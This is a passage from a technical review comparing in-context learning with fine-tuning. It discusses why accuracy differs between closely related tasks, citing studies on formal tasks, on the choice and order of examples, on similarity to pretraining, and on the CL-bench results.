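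Someone choosing between in-context learning and fine-tuning for a product manual should therefore test questions in both directions. A fine-tuned model might correctly give the tank size of a named machine but fail to name the machine with a 40-litre tank.

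## Why similar tasks get different accuracy, and whether it can be predicted

The same model can get very different accuracy on two tasks that belong to the same formal class, cover the same subject or even use the same texts. Such pairs help test the explanations so far, because the difference in accuracy must come from something the tasks don't share.

### Nine formal tasks

*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) reports the largest test of this kind, using nine computer science tasks and four non-reasoning models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5-MoE. De Wynter used synthetic data, which the models were unlikely to have memorised, and deliberately mislabelled 5% of the items. A model that has fully learned a task should therefore score 95%.

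The prompts held between 0 and 100 examples. One prompt style contained only the examples. The others added a description of the task, a description that the model had improved by trial and error, the code that generated the data, or a step-by-step solution to each example (chain of thought). Each model made 1.89 million predictions.

| Task | What the model decides | Memory needed | Best average | Examples | Random words as description | Simple classifier |
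|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern Matching | Whether "abcabb" occurs in a string | Fixed | 94 | 50 | 92 | 87 |
| Hamiltonian | Whether a path visits every point of a graph once | Fixed | 89 | 100 | 68 | – |
| Vending Machine (check) | Whether a stated final balance is right | Fixed | 81 | 10 | 78 | 84 |
| Parity | Whether a string has an even number of zeros | Fixed | 80 | 100 | 80 | 95 |
| Maze (complete) | Whether a few moves join two parts of a path | Fixed | 77 | 100 | 74 | – |
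| Stack | Whether adding and removing symbols gives the stated result | Growing | 73 | 50 | 56 | 72 |
| Maze (solve) | Whether a list of moves leads from start to exit | Fixed | 63 | 50 | 54 | – |
| Reversal | Whether the second half is the first half backwards | Growing | 61 | 100 | 51 | 72 |
| Vending Machine (compute) | What the final balance is | – | 16 | 5 | 8 | – |

*Accuracy in per cent, averaged over models, from de Wynter. The fourth and fifth columns give the best combination of prompt style and number of examples. The averages for Hamiltonian, Stack and Reversal leave out Mixtral, which ran out of tokens. Guessing gets about 50% on every task except the last.*

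A task needs only fixed memory if it can be solved by a finite-state automaton, a machine that reads the input once and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Parity needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". Stack and Reversal need a machine whose memory can grow with the input.

Seven of the nine tasks had their best average with 50 or 100 examples, more than the 32 that GPT-3 received on SuperGLUE. Four of those seven did best with 100, the most that de Wynter tried, so they could peak at a larger number.

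De Wynter reports accuracy differences of up to 31% between closely related tasks. That figure is the gap in percentage points between Pattern Matching and Maze (solve), which both need only fixed memory. The gap is 26 to 35 points in each of the four models, so a single weak model isn't the cause. Reversal and Stack differ by 12 points on average, and every model did better on Stack.

De Wynter also found that simple classifiers, such as decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods, beat average in-context accuracy on three of the five tasks they were run on. The best single language model beat them on every task but parity. The classifiers had 2,000 training items, at least 20 times as many as any prompt contained, and they aren't fine-tuned language models, so we can't tell from this comparison whether fine-tuning would have won. But a small neural network reached the 95% ceiling on parity,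 so the training data contained enough information to learn that task.

### How much the examples taught

In eight of the nine tasks, the best average came from a prompt that also described the task. The description for parity, for example, includes the rule that the label is 1 when the number of zeros is even. These scores therefore partly measure how well the models follow a stated rule.

The version with random words is a better test of learning from examples, because it replaces the description with irrelevant sentences about invented creatures. De Wynter emphasises that, with enough examples, accuracy with these prompts comes close to accuracy with real descriptions. The difference is 3 points or less on four of the yes-or-no tasks, but on the other four, accuracy is 9 to 21 points lower, and on Reversal and Maze (solve) it is near guessing. Without a usable description, the accuracy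 gap between Pattern Matching and Maze (solve) grows from 31 to 38 points.

In another of de Wynter's experiments, GPT-4o's average accuracy was about the same whether the examples in its prompt all had the same label or included both labels. This isn't surprising for prompts that describe the rule, but it was also true of prompts with nothing but examples, which averaged 48% with one label and 47% with both. Examples that all have the same label teach little except to always answer with that label, which would score 50%. So the averages over all tasks and prompt lengths are poor evidence that GPT-4o learned anything from bare examples. The high scores on particular tasks, such as 92% on Pattern Matching with a meaningless description, are much better evidence.

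### Whether formal class is the right measure

The six yes-or-no tasks that need fixed memory averaged 81%, and the two that need growing memory averaged 67%. Formal class may therefore affect accuracy, but two tasks are too few to be sure, and formal class clearly leaves most of the variation unexplained.

De Wynter argues that a general solver for a class of tasks should do equally well on all of them, and concludes that in-context learning isn't a robust way of learning. The unequal scores count against such a solver. But formal class describes what a machine needs when it reads one symbol at a time, and a transformer doesn't process a prompt that way. An automaton needs seven states for Pattern Matching and two for parity, yet the language models were more accurate on Pattern Matching. This may be because a network can check every position for "abcabb" at once, while parity depends on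 every digit.

Input length doesn't explain the ranking either. The Hamiltonian inputs are about 800 characters long, the Maze (solve) inputs about 450, and the parity strings about 18.

The number of steps fits the difference in accuracy better in one case, a pair of maze tasks. Both use the same kind of maze, but the model has to check at most a few moves in one and a whole route in the other. Average accuracy was 14 points higher on the task with fewer moves to check.

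The two vending machine tasks are harder to compare because one is a yes-or-no question. A model that worked out the right balance 16% of the time and otherwise guessed would score 58% (16 + 84/2) when asked to check a balance. The models scored 81%, so they probably had some way of spotting wrong balances without calculating the right one.

The tasks also use different symbols. Pattern Matching uses the letters a, b and c, while Reversal uses strings such as "ltintprk" and an emoticon. De Wynter thinks neither the tokens nor leaked data are the main cause of the results, partly because the models did well on several tasks and the differences between models narrowed with more examples. But Ghosh and colleagues found that changing only the tokens could matter more than changing the grammar. Running all nine tasks with the same symbols, where possible, would show how much of the difference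 in accuracy between tasks comes from their rules.

### The choice, order and format of examples

Accuracy also varies within a single task, because changing the examples or their order can change the model's answers. In 2022, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues showed that reordering a few examples could take a model from near the best known accuracy to little better than guessing. A year earlier, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-3 was more likely to predict labels that were frequent in the prompt, appeared near its end, or were common words in the pretraining data.

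Zhao and colleagues correct this bias with calibration, which measures it using an empty question. Suppose the prompt ends with "N/A" in place of a film review, and the model still gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 and "negative" 0.3. For a real review, it gives 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing each probability by its value for the empty question gives 0.86 for "positive" and 1.33 for "negative", so the corrected answer is "negative". Calibration can remove a general preference for one label, but it can't supply a rule the model hasn't inferred.

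Those results came from older models and short prompts. With hundreds of examples, Bertsch and colleagues found that order mattered less for classification, but Chung and colleagues found that it mattered more for reasoning tasks. De Wynter found almost no effect on average. GPT-4o scored 48% whether its examples were in a fixed order or shuffled, and 43% when each question came with a newly drawn set. The effect on a single task could still be large, even if such effects largely cancel out in an average. On Stack, GPT-4o's best chain-of-thought score was 71% in the original order and 92% after shuffling.

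Format matters most when there are few examples. With two examples and no description, average accuracy on the yes-or-no tasks was as low as 9%, far below guessing, because the scoring program couldn't read many of the answers. Leaving out unreadable answers raised average accuracy from 43% to 53% for example-only prompts, but only from 53% to 56% for prompts with a description. A ranking of tasks based on very short prompts may therefore mostly show on which tasks the model happened to pick up the answer format.

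Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, give a theoretical reason why wording should matter less in longer prompts. For an ideal Bayesian learner, the difference that two wordings can make to the probability of an answer is at most

2β · e^(−αN)

where N is the number of examples, and α and β are constants that depend on the tasks. If α is 0.1, the limit halves about every seven examples. The result applies with high probability once there are enough examples, and it covers missing instructions and ones that are wrong in the same way every time. It doesn't cover prompts where each example has a different wrong instruction.

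For a real model, Tong and colleagues add a second term, the model's average distance from the ideal learner, which doesn't shrink with more examples. The results with random-word prompts may reflect this term. On Pattern Matching and parity, losing the description hardly matters once there are enough examples, as it would for an ideal learner. On the Hamiltonian task, the best score with random words is still 21 points lower, so either the models are far from ideal there or 100 examples aren't enough.

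### Questions that almost any examples solve, and questions that almost none do

An experimenter can separate the effect of the examples from the difficulty of the task by asking the same question many times with different examples. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Easier to Judge than to Find* for five classification datasets with Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each test question, they drew 1,000 random prompts, each containing one example of each class, and recorded how often the model answered correctly. A task's expected accuracy with random examples is the average of this success rate, ρ(q), over its questions q.

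A model with 80% accuracy might answer every question correctly with 80% of prompts, in which case the choice of examples matters for every question. Or it might answer 80% of the questions correctly with every prompt and the rest with none, in which case the choice of examples doesn't matter.

| Dataset | Llama: usually right | Llama: depends on the examples | Llama: almost never right | Qwen: usually right | Qwen: depends on the examples | Qwen: almost never right |
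|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment, two classes) | 94.0 | 0.7 | 5.3 | 92.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| AG News (topics) | 81.5 | 6.6 | 11.9 | 78.1 | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| TREC (types of question) | 64.4 | 28.1 | 7.4 | 73.2 | 18.1 | 8.7 |
| MNLI (implication) | 62.9 | 11.2 | 25.8 | 84.1 | 6.0 | 9.9 |
| SST-5 (sentiment, five classes) | 43.7 | 17.9 | 38.4 | 43.7 | 15.2 | 41.1 |

*Share of test questions in per cent, from Wang and colleagues. The middle group combines two of theirs. "Usually right" means with at least 75% of random prompts, and "almost never right" means with fewer than 10%.*

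The real datasets are closer to the second case. Questions in the top group were answered correctly with 96 to nearly 100% of prompts, and those in the bottom group with at most 8%. Between 72 and 99% of questions fall into these two groups, so the choice of examples makes a large difference to only a minority of questions.

SST-2 and SST-5 are the closest pair of tasks in the study, since both use sentences from the same collection of film reviews. SST-2 has two classes, positive and negative, while SST-5 has five, from very negative to very positive. With random examples, Llama got 94.9% right on SST-2 and 46.6% on SST-5. Most of this 48-point gap comes from questions that Llama gets wrong with almost every prompt. Some may have no clear answer, because people can disagree about whether a review is positive or very positive. Fine-tuning would have trouble with those too, so low in-context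 accuracy on SST-5 doesn't by itself suggest that fine-tuning would do much better.

Choosing better examples had a smaller effect. Wang and colleagues trained small models to judge whether a set of examples would work for a given question, then used the first set that passed. This raised average accuracy from 73.3% to 77.6% for Llama and from 77.8% to 82.9% for Qwen. Judging from the reported percentages, each dataset appears to have had about 150 test questions, so differences of a few points on one dataset could be due to chance.

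Difficulty also depends on the model, so a question can be labeled "hard" only for a particular model. On MNLI, Llama almost never answered correctly on 25.8% of questions, compared with 9.9% for Qwen. Ghosh and colleagues suspected that Qwen-2.5-7B had seen MNLI in pretraining, which could explain some of the gap.

Predicting a question's difficulty from its text worked less well. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to assign each question to one of four difficulty levels, and it was right 49 to 89% of the time. But in five of the ten combinations of model and dataset, always choosing the most common level would have been more accurate. On SST-2 with Llama, for example, the classifier scored 88.7%, while always choosing the easiest level would have scored 94.0%.

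Their system also flagged questions it predicted would fail. About 88% of its flags were correct, but it flagged only 2.2% of questions, while about 17% were in the bottom group, so it caught roughly one in eight of the questions in that group.

This method could help explain a gap between in-context learning and fine-tuning. Someone could fine-tune the same model and see which group the newly solved questions come from. If most came from the middle group, the model might also have solved them with better examples in the prompt. If most came from the bottom group, the model probably needed more examples or a change to its weights.

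### Predicting accuracy from similarity to pretraining

Other researchers have tried to predict accuracy for whole tasks, but only for in-context learning, so even a good prediction wouldn't show whether fine-tuning would do better.

Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Quantifying How Pre-Training and Context Benefit In-Context Learning*, predict that in-context learning works better on tasks similar to those in pretraining. They measure the difference between two tasks by KL divergence, which is zero when the tasks produce the same distribution of text and grows as the distributions move apart. One condition in their theorem concerns the number of examples, n:

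n > 9σ² / D²

D is the KL divergence between the true task and an alternative, and σ² is an upper bound on how much the evidence varies from one example to the next. If σ² is 1 and D is 0.5, the model needs more than 36 examples. If D is 0.25, it needs more than 144. When this and the other conditions hold, the model's most probable answer is very likely to be the best possible one.

The theorem also requires the target task to be closer to the pretraining tasks, on average, than any other candidate task is, and this condition is much harder to meet. Only one task can satisfy it for a given model, but real language models can learn many different tasks from prompts, so the theorem can't explain most of their successes.

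Song and colleagues tested the general idea on GPT-2, using extra fine-tuning on other tasks in place of pretraining. They measured similarity by learning a few special vectors for each task and comparing the vectors' directions. On the target task, detecting hate speech in tweets, in-context accuracy was 62% after training on one similar task and 59% after training on one dissimilar task. Across eight mixtures of tasks, accuracy ranged from 59 to 64%, and adding more similar tasks didn't always help.

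The effect was clearer in the larger GPT2-XL. On IMDB film reviews, the model scored 95.7% after training on two similar tasks and 84.7% after training on two dissimilar ones. On Yelp reviews, the scores were 91.1% and 87.8%. Similarity correctly predicted which training tasks would give higher accuracy in these comparisons, but we can't tell how much of the gain came from better use of the examples. Training on similar tasks could also make the model better at judging reviews without a prompt, and it might help later fine-tuning just as much.

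### Distance from pretraining and ambiguous examples

Tong and colleagues combine similarity with a second factor, how clearly the examples identify the task. In simplified form, their main bound is

error on a new prompt ≤ C · κ^(L²) · (largest error on pretraining prompts)

C is a constant. κ is greater than 1 and grows with the distance from pretraining. L measures how abruptly the error can change between the new prompt and a pretraining prompt. L is large when the examples fit several tasks, because a small change to the prompt can then change which task looks most likely. With κ = 2, the factor κ^(L²) rises from 2 at L = 1 to 16 at L = 2 and 512 at L = 3.

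The bound limits how large the error can be but doesn't predict the actual accuracy, so a high bound doesn't mean that the model will fail. Nobody can calculate κ or L for an ordinary language model without knowing its pretraining prompts, so the researchers could only test whether accuracy moves in the predicted direction.

The test of distance used three versions of Llama-3.2-3B: the base model, one trained on 20,000 separate six-digit additions, and one trained on the same additions joined into a single long prompt. On six-digit problems, the versions with more in-context ability did better, as predicted. As the numbers grew to ten digits, all three fell to similarly low accuracy. The experiment used fine-tuning only to vary the models' in-context ability, so it doesn't compare fine-tuning with prompting.

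To test the effect of ambiguity, they compared examples that fit only one rule with examples that fit more than one, using the country-to-sport task described earlier and a task that matches companies with people.

| Task | Model | Ambiguous examples | Identifying examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to sport | Qwen 30B | 16.4 | 55.9 |
| Country to sport | Qwen 235B | 20.2 | 60.2 |
| Company to person | Qwen 30B | 82.0 | 99.0 |
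| Company to person | Qwen 235B | 64.8 | 84.5 |

*Accuracy in per cent with eight examples, from Tong and colleagues.*

Examples that identified the intended rule raised accuracy in every case, by 17 to 40 points. These gains are larger than those Wang and colleagues got from choosing examples, probably because Tong and colleagues built the two sets to be as different as possible. The theory predicted which set would do better, but not that the gain would be about twice as large for sports, or that the smaller model would do better at naming people. Ambiguity might also affect fine-tuning, since a model trained on the same eight examples would have no more information about which rule was intended.

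### Rules and knowledge supplied in the prompt

If novelty were the main obstacle, all tasks that depend on information absent from pretraining should be hard. CL-bench, a benchmark by Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), has 1,899 such tasks. Each comes with a long text containing the information the model needs, such as the laws of an invented country, the manual for a new product or a set of experimental results. The benchmark mostly tests learning from documents, not from solved examples. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced about 17,500 requirements for solving the tasks to their source and found that 72% were explicit in the text and only 2% were implied by an example.

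The texts are necessary. Without them, GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks, according to *ContextGuard* (2026). With them, it solved 23.7% of the full set, the best result among the ten models that Dou and colleagues tested, which averaged 17.2%.

These scores are lower than they would be under ordinary marking, because an answer has to meet every one of about 17 criteria. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve about a quarter of the tasks.

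On average, models solved 17 to 19% of tasks about specialist knowledge, stated rules and procedures, but only 12% of tasks that required finding a pattern in data or reasoning about a simulation. Following a stated rule may be easier than learning one, but that can't fully explain the variation, because results also differed widely among tasks with stated rules. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks about laws and regulations, but most solved fewer than 15% of the tasks about invented mathematical systems.

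Subject matter was an equally poor guide to accuracy. CL-bench has a second group of legal tasks, which ask for advice on a complicated case instead of the application of a particular provision. All the models scored lower on these, Qwen 3 Max by more than 25 points. Solve rates also fell as the input got longer, by over 20 points for Claude Opus 4.5. The type of task and the length of the input could therefore be used to guess roughly which tasks would be harder, but Dou and colleagues found these patterns in the results and didn't test whether they held on new tasks.

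Newer models have made some progress. Doroshenko, who tracks benchmark records in a newsletter, lists GPT-5.4 at 27.9%. *CL-bench Life* (2026), which uses a related benchmark of everyday material such as bank statements, reports that the same model scores 19.3% with the material and 1.7% without it. Models released since then may do considerably better.

Dou and colleagues suggest that learning from a supplied text could be an alternative to fine-tuning for specialist subjects. To test that, someone would have to train a model on the CL-bench texts and then give it the same tasks without the texts. Ordinary fine-tuning could do badly on such a test because of the reversal curse, even though prompting solves only a quarter of the tasks.
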